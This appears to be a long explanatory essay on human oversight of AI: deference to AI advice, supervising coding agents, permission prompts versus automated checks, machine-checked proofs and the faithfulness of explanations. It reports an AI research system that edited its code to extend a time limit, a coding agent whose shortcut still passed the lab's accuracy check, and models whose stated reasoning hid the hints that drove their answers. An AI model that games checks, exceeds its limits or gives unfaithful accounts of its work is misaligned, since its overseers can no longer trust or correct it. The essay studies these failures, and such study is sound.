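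The objection is a reason for people to learn where a system fails, not to defer less in general. A hospital can't learn this from a single accuracy figure or from a doctor's general unease about the software. It could instead test the system separately on, say, children, patients with implants and images from older machines, and tell doctors which results were poor.

### Who notices the warning signs?

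Lange's four exceptions protect people only if someone notices when one applies. Human experts often hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their knowledge. Lange argues that AI systems lack these signs, and that users may wrongly assume a successful system has already considered whatever they know. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention, the problem gets worse as a system's record improves, because exceptions become rarer and people are less likely to be looking when one occurs.

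Some of this work can be done by people other than the one who receives the advice. An auditor can compare a sample of the system's answers with the confirmed diagnoses and discover a recurring error that no individual doctor would see. The doctor could then defer to the system in most cases. But an auditor doesn't have evidence that exists only at the bedside. If a patient mentions a medicine that is missing from the records, only the doctor can recognise that the system did not take it into account. To catch such omissions, a hospital would do better to ask doctors what the system could not have known than to ask them to repeat its analysis.

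### Many users, one model

If everyone defers to the same model, they share its mistakes. Suppose doctors across a country each misdiagnose 20% of patients, but seldom the same patients. A misdiagnosed patient can see another doctor, who will probably get it right. If all the doctors instead follow a single model that is wrong 10% of the time, half as many patients are misdiagnosed, but those patients may get the same wrong diagnosis wherever they go. The difference would be smaller in practice, because real doctors read the same textbooks and so share some mistakes too. Deferring to the model can still be the best policy for each doctor while depriving patients of an independent second opinion.

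In research, the danger is that people mistake agreement for confirmation. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers behind the Anthropic trial warn of "false consensus" among teams that use the same model, and of less independent reviews of AI safety. If ten teams reach the same conclusion because the same agent steered them towards the same methods, their results provide much less evidence than ten separate analyses would.

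*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) builds on a project in which many research teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis of that project found that researchers' own views on immigration influenced their results, through choices such as which countries and survey years to include. In the 2026 study, when experimenters gave two AI coding agents an anti-immigration belief in the prompt, the agents' average estimates changed only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Using agents might therefore remove one kind of human bias, but it could also conceal how much a result depends on choices that other competent researchers would have made differently.

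### Choices that depend on values

The track-record argument applies only to questions whose answers someone can check. MAI-DxO can be more reliable than a physician at identifying a patient's disease. But whether the patient should accept a risky treatment for a small chance of a longer life depends partly on what the patient wants, and a high score in diagnosis does not qualify a system to make that choice.

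Technical choices can involve values too. The analysts in the Anthropic trial were deciding whose results mattered most when they chose how to weight the farms. Weighting by production shows how the advice affected the cooperative's total output, so large farms dominate the estimate, while weighting each farm equally gives a smallholder as much influence as the largest member. An agent can explain this difference well, but its statistical accuracy doesn't make the weighting it recommends the right one for the cooperative.

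That doesn't mean the analyst should decide, because the analyst's preference may be just as arbitrary from the members' point of view, and nobody elected the analyst either. Before signing an analysis, Turner, who writes about data science, wants to be able to explain why each choice fits the question and how the alternatives might change the conclusions. In the cooperative's case, the analyst could defer to the agent on how to calculate both versions of the estimate and give both to the board. If the service passes the threshold under one weighting and fails under the other, the board can decide whether it is running the service for the total harvest or for the typical member.

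## Supervising AI agents

Screening software gives a radiologist one answer per scan, which the radiologist can check against the same images, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before it returns anything. The person supplies a goal, a language model turns it into a plan, and the agent carries out the plan by running code, editing files and using other programs. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action, meaning that they hand over both the task and the judgement about how to do it. A researcher who tells a program to average a column of numbers delegates only an action, but one who asks an agent whether a drug worked also lets it choose which patients to count and what to do about missing data.

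An agent can make bad choices without anything breaking down. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, and some of the system's experiments exceeded the testers' time limit. Instead of making the experiments faster, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and no later step repairs a mistake, the agent will complete 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so this estimate is too pessimistic. But even someone who would accept a single recommendation from a system that is right 99% of the time has good reason to check its work on a long task.

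### One fly for the whole group

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fruit flies moved when a small light above them was on and when it was off. The data came from videos in which tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame.

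The scientists expected the agent to calculate two averages for each fly, one for each state of the light, and then average those figures across the group. Averaging within each fly first matters because the biologists want to learn about flies, and flies differ. If an agent pooled all the frames instead, a fly that the software had tracked for longer would count for more.

The agent did neither, and instead used one fly with a lot of data to stand in for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the margin the lab had set for a correct answer. The agent also produced a tidy output file. The scientists thought it had succeeded, and found the shortcut only when they checked how it had reached the numbers.

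Suppose five flies slow down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres per second when the light comes on, an average of 6. An agent that looks only at the third fly would report the correct average, while one that looks only at the fifth would report 10. The two output files would look equally tidy, and neither would show how much the flies vary.

Passi and Singh call the space where such failures occur the "goal-plan-execution gap". The agent can go wrong when it turns the goal into a plan, for example if nobody has told it to treat each fly separately. It can also write down the right plan and then skip a step. Someone who sees only the goal and the final numbers will notice neither error. The analysts in Anthropic's trial were choosing between defensible methods, but here the agent broke the lab's rule and still got an acceptable number.

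### Auditing, monitoring and steering

To supervise an agent, in Passi and Singh's account, a person needs four things:

- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail;
- observation of its intermediate steps as well as its output, in a form the person can interpret;
- control over how it works, such as limits on which files it may open;
- intervention, which means stepping in to pause, correct or undo its work in time.

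Intervention depends on the other three. A stop button would not have helped with the flies, because nothing looked wrong. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, developers put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. A user who can stop an agent but doesn't know what it has done can easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

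The first two items roughly correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two to causal power. The list does not include self-control or fitting intentions, though Passi and Singh ask employers to give overseers enough time, training and authority.

The lab caught the shortcut by auditing after the run. Such an audit can reveal a bad method behind a good number, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a file or sending money, and it can take a lot of reading. In one study that Passi and Singh describe, researchers asked a team of five agents which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. A user can't safely skip the log and ask the agent what it did, because its account may be wrong.

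Live monitoring can catch an agent that is stuck or has left its plan while there is still time to stop it. But the person monitoring has to interpret the same large amount of information as an auditor, at the speed the agent works. Passi and Singh therefore want developers to show a few cues about the agent's method instead of a scrolling record of everything. In the fly task, a count of the flies included in the average would probably have been enough.

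People steer an agent before it runs by writing instructions, setting permissions or breaking the task into smaller pieces. An instruction to average each fly's data first might well have prevented the shortcut. But people can only rule out mistakes they foresee, and the more of the method they spell out, the less work they save by delegating. The lab's scientists also worried that a very detailed prompt would give the agent the solution they were supposed to be testing it on.

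Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 software developers how they supervise AI agents. The developers steered their agents beforehand and reviewed the code afterwards, but they rarely watched the agents work. Most never chose to read the agent's reasoning. They suspected trouble when an agent took unusually long. One developer found it more reliable to stop the agent and start again than to correct it midway.

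Reviewing was hard because the developers understood the code less well than if they had written it themselves. Each correction could also change other parts of the program, which then needed another review. Many took shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A scientist who relied on the plan in this way in the fly task could have approved a good plan and missed the step that the agent left out.

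The developers took these shortcuts only in some of their work. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes they didn't much care about. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Agents have improved a great deal since then, which probably makes careful review harder to keep up.

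### Permission prompts

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file it wrote and every command it ran, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. This kept the user in the loop at each step, but it also meant that nobody could start a large task and walk away.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the figure alone doesn't prove much, since most commands are harmless. It is more telling that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Evidently they do disagree with the agent when it asks about something they have a view on.

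Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall; the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

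We calculate from these results that adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the check missed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16. Human review was most needed for the commands that the check missed, but the testers were worse at catching those than the ones the check caught.

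The experiment has limits. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they may have read less carefully than a developer who could lose a customer database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than usual. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the check blocks safe ones.

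Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The check allows an action unless it looks irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's environment. If the check blocks an action, Claude usually tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

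A user who watches the agent in this mode is on the loop, while one who steps away is out of the loop for anything it does in the meantime, unless it stops to ask. Many users had already chosen to be out of the loop with less protection. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands. For these users, the automated check replaced very little human review.

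### How much work there is to supervise

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, working without help, the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a model once it is trained.

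A researcher who delegates ten three-hour tasks gets back work that would have taken a person up to thirty hours. At OpenAI's average, four or five will be complete, and someone has to find out which. Some failures will be obvious because the program crashes. If checking the other tasks takes even a quarter of the time needed to do them by hand, checking all ten takes most of a working day. The uneven success rates make checking harder to plan, because a person who has learned to trust an agent with one kind of task may also trust it with another.

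eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the six months before September, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention.

People outside AI companies delegate long tasks too. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had given the agent at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. A model estimated these times, so they are rough.

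### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Users are trying to get their own work done while also being expected to judge each action the agent proposes, remember its plan and foresee what could go wrong. The agent produces information faster than they can read it and keeps asking for approval, so they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over time, they also do less of the underlying work themselves and may lose the skill to judge it, while newcomers may never acquire that skill.

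Developers often use people's approval to evaluate and train their systems. Suppose an agent can present a plan either as a detailed page that mentions a risk to customer records or as three confident lines. An alert reviewer who gets the page asks about the risk, while a tired reviewer who gets the three lines approves them. If approval counts as success, training will favour plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it, and these plans make the next reviewer less likely to notice a problem.

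The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, since testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. But that decline happened within a session, and a night's sleep might reverse it. A lasting loss of skill would be a different and more serious problem, which the experiment did not test for. Mitchell and colleagues say the training loop is possible. They cite research in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them, but do not identify an agent whose plans have become less informative in this way. Passi is also an author of the laboratory fieldwork and the developer interviews, so the three publications are less independent than they might seem.

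Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The researchers partly agree that better logs and explanations will solve the problem, but point out that reading a log takes attention that the agent has already used up. They also argue that even well-aligned agents will need oversight, because users have conflicting needs and an agent flexible enough to serve them all will sometimes fail.

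Proposed remedies include changes to the software, such as grouping related actions into one review, and changes to the job, such as breaks and rotation. Another is to prevent people from approving agent output that benefits them.

### Interrupting instead of approving

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's February study of its own users, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

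Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but do so by letting routine steps pass and stepping in when something needs correcting. On this view, requiring people to approve every action would waste their attention on steps that are nearly always fine, and Anthropic advises policymakers against such requirements. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to stop a system, but not that they approve each of its steps.

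The rise in interruptions is limited evidence of good oversight, because much of it is ordinary collaboration. In a sample of interruptions classified by Claude, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input, and the figures don't show whether people interrupted the right runs. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents, so some interruptions may come from people who noticed only that a run was taking too long.

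Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This saves the user from having to watch. But the agent then partly determines when a person gets involved, and it will not ask about a shortcut it is not uncertain about.

Programmers can let an agent proceed and then run its code to see whether it works. Anthropic warns that in law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so people in those fields may be slower to supervise agents this way, or may have to do it differently.

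Both sides agree that people should not have to approve everything. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save human attention for decisions that need judgement. The two sides disagree about what happens to users once the approval prompts are gone. Anthropic's data show that experienced users still intervene, but not whether they can still recognise bad work.

Selective interruption works well when an agent is stuck in a loop or about to do something visibly destructive. It would probably not have caught the agent that measured one fly, because that run went smoothly. To find the mistake, someone had to know that the lab averages each fly first and check how the agent had calculated the result. A biologist who no longer has to answer fifty permission prompts has more time to do that.

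## Understanding and explanation

A biologist who has memorised the rule "average each fly first" can check whether an agent followed it, but one who understands the rule also knows that it is needed because flies differ. That biologist could say that the rule wouldn't matter if all flies moved alike, and would recognise the same mistake in a hospital study that counted each visit as a separate patient. Understanding, in this sense, means knowing why something is true well enough to predict what would change it and notice when it fails.

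### What understanding requires

The definition draws on three philosophers. Stephen Grimm holds that people who understand why something happened grasp what it depended on, so they can say what would have happened if things had been different. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), lists the abilities involved, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. Henk de Regt's test, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), is whether scientists can see roughly what a theory implies without doing the full calculation. For example, a physicist who pictures a heated gas as faster molecules hitting the walls harder can tell at once that the pressure in a sealed container will rise.

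Three practical tests of understanding are whether a person can answer what-if questions, apply what they have learned to a new case and notice a failure. Suppose software finds bleeding in brain scans by detecting bright areas, because fresh blood looks bright. A radiologist who understands this can predict that the software may miss an older bleed, which has darkened. They would also expect false alarms from calcium deposits, which are bright too, and would double-check alerts in places where calcium is common.

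Someone can know a true explanation without understanding it. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a parent tells a small child that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child can correctly say what caused the fire, but does not know how faulty wiring starts one, and so could not say whether switching off the electricity would have prevented it.

Trust can be justified without understanding. A junior doctor who defers to well-tested software on a night shift may have excellent reasons to believe its answer without knowing why it is right. But if the software starts to fail, the doctor will probably find out from someone else.

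People are poor judges of how well they understand the way something works. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for knowledge of plain facts and film plots. An institution will therefore learn little by asking its overseers whether they understand a system. It would learn more by asking them to predict what the system will do with ten unfamiliar cases.

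Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, as Grimm thinks and Hills denies. The dispute matters here mainly because people can pass on a lot of knowledge just by stating it. The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that nobody can pass on deep understanding that way. Teachers and books can guide students, but students have to question the ideas and rebuild them for themselves, which is why mathematics courses set problems. If Cohn is right, people would have to do the same with even a perfect explanation from an AI system to understand it deeply.

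### A proof of 17 million lines

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians became certain that the hypothesis was true, but none of them fully understood why. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A formula gives roughly how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of x. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a reader would need about 590 days to get through the code. There was no paper to read instead, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked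 in Lean*.

People could still establish within a day that the proof was right. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four grounds for certifying it:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
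- Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, which itself relies on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

So people read the short statement and left the 17 million lines to the checkers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports repeating the checks on university servers, where one independent checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas without finding an error. Trust based on these checks is about as well founded as trust in a machine can be, but the checks do not explain why the hypothesis is true. Even Alpöge, who steered the approach, acknowledges not having mastered much of the mathematics Claude used near the end.

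Understanding comes in degrees, and mathematicians began to gain some almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, reduces the argument to one hard estimate about sums over primes and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it. Someone who has followed the guide could probably answer a few what-if questions, such as what a weaker estimate would have proved, but could not explain why the estimate holds.

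Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page working draft written with the help of three AI systems, has a similar gap. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, reduces that inequality to thirteen other claims, and proves none of them outright. On November 25 a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The checkers accepted this version too, so mathematicians are no more certain than before, but they have far less to study.

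In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked three results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first because people could read it. A proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations came second because its strategy was clear but it still needed a proper write-up. The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis proof came last. All three had versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so the ranking does not reflect how certain the results are.

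A proof that people can read may also be wrong. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that readers used AI models to find problems in it within hours. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible one, which explains why the statement is true. Mathematicians seldom had to choose between the two, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a real solution must be both, and by that standard the Riemann hypothesis is not yet solved, even though it has a proof.

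### Why mathematicians want more than an answer

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem almost always had a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that if AI produces answers faster than people can absorb them, this transmission of ideas will break down.

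Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined to sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems mainly in order to understand to those who value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. Gowers thinks having both has been good for mathematics, and doesn't want to tell the second group that they have the wrong temperament.

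Gowers does agree that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about eleven, while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Gowers wrote out the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6

The numbers always end in a constant row. Noticing this did not prove the theorem, but because Gowers had found difference sequences on his own, he understood them much better when teachers later covered them. A child who had asked an AI system for the proof would have missed that understanding.

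Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees more sharply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians already use theorems they have never fully understood, and that some proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are too long for any one person to absorb. On this view, a machine proof that people have verified but not understood is one more tool. This is right about people who only use a result. Many theorems in number theory begin "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without having followed any of the proof.

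But in Nguyen's example, many people together understood the whole, and each could answer questions about their own part. As of early December 2026, the people studying the Riemann proof do not understand all of it, even collectively. Someone who wants to adapt its method to another problem can ask only the AI about the hardest steps. This difficulty may be temporary. In September, Cohn complained that current models solved problems much better than they explained them, but AI has since helped produce both the shorter proof and Rubinstein's guide.

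In the same exchange, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan accepts that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities have spent decades rewarding people for publishing results. On this view, machines that produce results very quickly are doing what the profession has long rewarded. A hospital could have a similar problem if it wants radiologists to understand their software but pays them by the scan.

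In mathematics, the Lean proof checker catches any invalid step, so nobody has to understand a proof to keep errors out of it. A bank has no such checker for its loan refusals, and a hospital often learns the correct diagnosis too late to help the patient. Unless they find another reliable test, both depend on a person who knows enough to notice when an answer looks wrong.

### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

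People can sometimes learn concepts from a superhuman system. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search of AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts human players lacked. The researchers kept a concept only if another AI could learn it from examples, which showed that it carried usable information. The concept also had to be new, which they judged by comparing the mathematical structure of AlphaZero's games with that of human games.

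Four of the world's leading grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. They first worked on a set of chess positions unaided, as a baseline. Next they studied positions that illustrated each concept, along with AlphaZero's moves, and then worked on new positions that called for the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The grandmasters passed one of the tests of understanding by applying what they had learned to cases they had not seen. They learned largely from examples, without a written explanation of each concept. The experiment did not show that they could say when a concept would fail. It compared each player's score with their own earlier one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. The researchers also looked only for concepts with a simple mathematical form and selected those that were teachable,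 so nobody knows what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn this way.

Few institutions could copy the method, because it required a research team to extract the concepts and some of the best players alive to learn them. Still, it is evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system instead of having to compete with it or obey it.

### Four kinds of explanation

In oversight, an explanation is information offered to a person about why a system produced an output. Developers can provide several kinds. The table shows what each might look like when software refuses someone a loan.

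| Kind | Example | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | An unpaid bill and a short employment record counted most | How the features combine, and whether they ought to count |
| Counterfactual | With the bill paid, the software would have approved the loan | Other changes that would have had the same effect |
| Similar cases | Three earlier applicants with similar records, all of whom defaulted | In what respect the software treats them as similar |
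| Stated reasoning | A paragraph in which a language model justifies the refusal | Whether the paragraph describes what led to the refusal |

A counterfactual answers a single what-if question, which is often all the applicant needs. The EU's Court of Justice suggested that a credit agency could give this kind of information. The loan officer who oversees the software needs more, because an officer who has read only the explanation for the case at hand can do little except repeat it. After reading a hundred counterfactuals, the officer may begin to anticipate the next one, and to that extent understands the software.

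### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what led the system to its output, and merely persuasive if it only makes the output seem reasonable. Suppose the loan software relies on the applicant's postcode, but the explanation cites a short employment record, which is common in that postcode. The explanation sounds sensible and fits most of the refusals, but an applicant who stays in the same job for two more years and reapplies will be refused again.

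Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the factor it cites and seeing whether the output changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues changed the system itself, replacing what image-classifying networks had learned with random numbers. Some methods for highlighting the "important" parts of an image still produced much the same picture. Those highlights had mostly followed the outlines of objects in the image, so they could reassure a viewer without revealing anything the network had learned.

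A language model's stated reasoning can have the same defect. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that left out what had prompted it. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but anyone who reviews a model's reasoning would need to know that model's figure.

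Written mathematics can also be unfaithful. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written argument. The code passing Lean's checks therefore does not verify the written version. Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a written proof. Whoever finishes a readable account of the Riemann proof will have to show that it matches the code.

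Faithful explanations are most useful when the system's reasoning is poor. *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier deliberately trained badly, so that it told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its answers. Once they also saw which parts of each image had driven the answer, only 3 still trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25.

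These students needed no training to use the explanation because anyone can see that snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. If the explanation had highlighted some obscure texture instead, its faithfulness would not have been enough. Similarly, the 17 million lines of Lean are a completely faithful record of the Riemann proof but are useless as an explanation for most purposes.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

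*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad, as researchers had expected for several years. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive and answered questions from an American law school entrance test. The AI advising them was about as accurate as they were, which left room for each to correct the other. People did better with the AI's advice, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. They therefore reduced both the wrongful overrides, f, and the errors caught, d, in the break-even test for human review.

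Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. If software marks a route through a maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If software highlights the word "smooth" in a beer review, the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the writer liked the beer. Most explanations in earlier experiments were of the second kind. They described what the AI had detected, but people still had to solve the problem again themselves.

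A simple calculation shows why the cost of checking matters. Let a be the probability that the software is right, L the cost of an error nobody catches, and v the cost of a check that would catch it. Checking is worthwhile if

v < (1 − a) × L.

Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and an undetected error causes an hour of extra work. Checking a decision is then worthwhile if it takes less than three minutes. An explanation that cuts the check from ten minutes to two gives a sensible person a reason to start checking. But if another explanation also allows a two-minute check and convinces that person the software is right 99% of the time, the time worth spending on a check falls to 36 seconds and they would stop checking. That explanation does harm if the software is still right only 95% of the time.

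*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard to solve unaided, people who saw an easily checked explanation accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw none. In easy mazes, the explanation made little difference, since people could check the answer nearly as quickly without it.

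Verification and understanding remain separate aims. The Lean proof is the ideal explanation by Fok and Weld's standard, because anyone with enough computing power can verify it, but it helps people understand almost nothing. An easy way to check may be enough for an overseer who handles one case at a time. The person who decides whether the hospital should keep using the software has to anticipate its failures, and can't do that from any single check. Many decisions also can't be checked easily. A radiologist can look again at a suspicious area, but may need a biopsy to know whether it is cancer.

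People don't always check advice, even when they have the means to. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists and doctors from emergency and internal medicine saw chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The advice was either right or wrong, and was labelled as coming from an AI or from a radiologist. Both groups of doctors followed wrong advice from either source, even though they had the X-ray in front of them, and those with less experience of reading X-rays followed it more. An easy check of the kind Fok and Weld describe would have to be easy for the particular doctor, because an emergency doctor may learn very little from a glance that settles the matter for a radiologist.

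### Trials with doctors

Experiments with clinicians mostly support this cautious view. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians short case histories of patients with acute breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate AI, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a version that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

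| AI's predictions | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The figures show the change from unaided accuracy. The biased AI's heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so they should have revealed the bias, as the snow did with the wolves. But they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of lost accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. Evidently, not many clinicians asked why the AI was highlighting the wrong part of an X-ray. Two-thirds of them had not known that an AI could be biased in this way.

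Explanations can also increase confidence without increasing accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 116 dermatologists assess images of skin lesions, first alone, then with an AI's verdict, and finally with a verdict explained in terms dermatologists use. The verdicts improved their accuracy. Adding explanations did not significantly improve it further, but the dermatologists trusted the AI more and were more confident in their own diagnoses. That added confidence is welcome when the diagnosis is right, but it could also reflect an illusion of explanatory depth.

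The kind of explanation affects how accurately people decide with AI advice. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice that came with either the suspicious region highlighted or similar images from earlier patients. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with highlights and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. At these rates, highlights lead to more correct diagnoses overall if the AI is right in more than a quarter of cases, as any usable system would be. But when the AI was wrong, roughly three out of four diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation.

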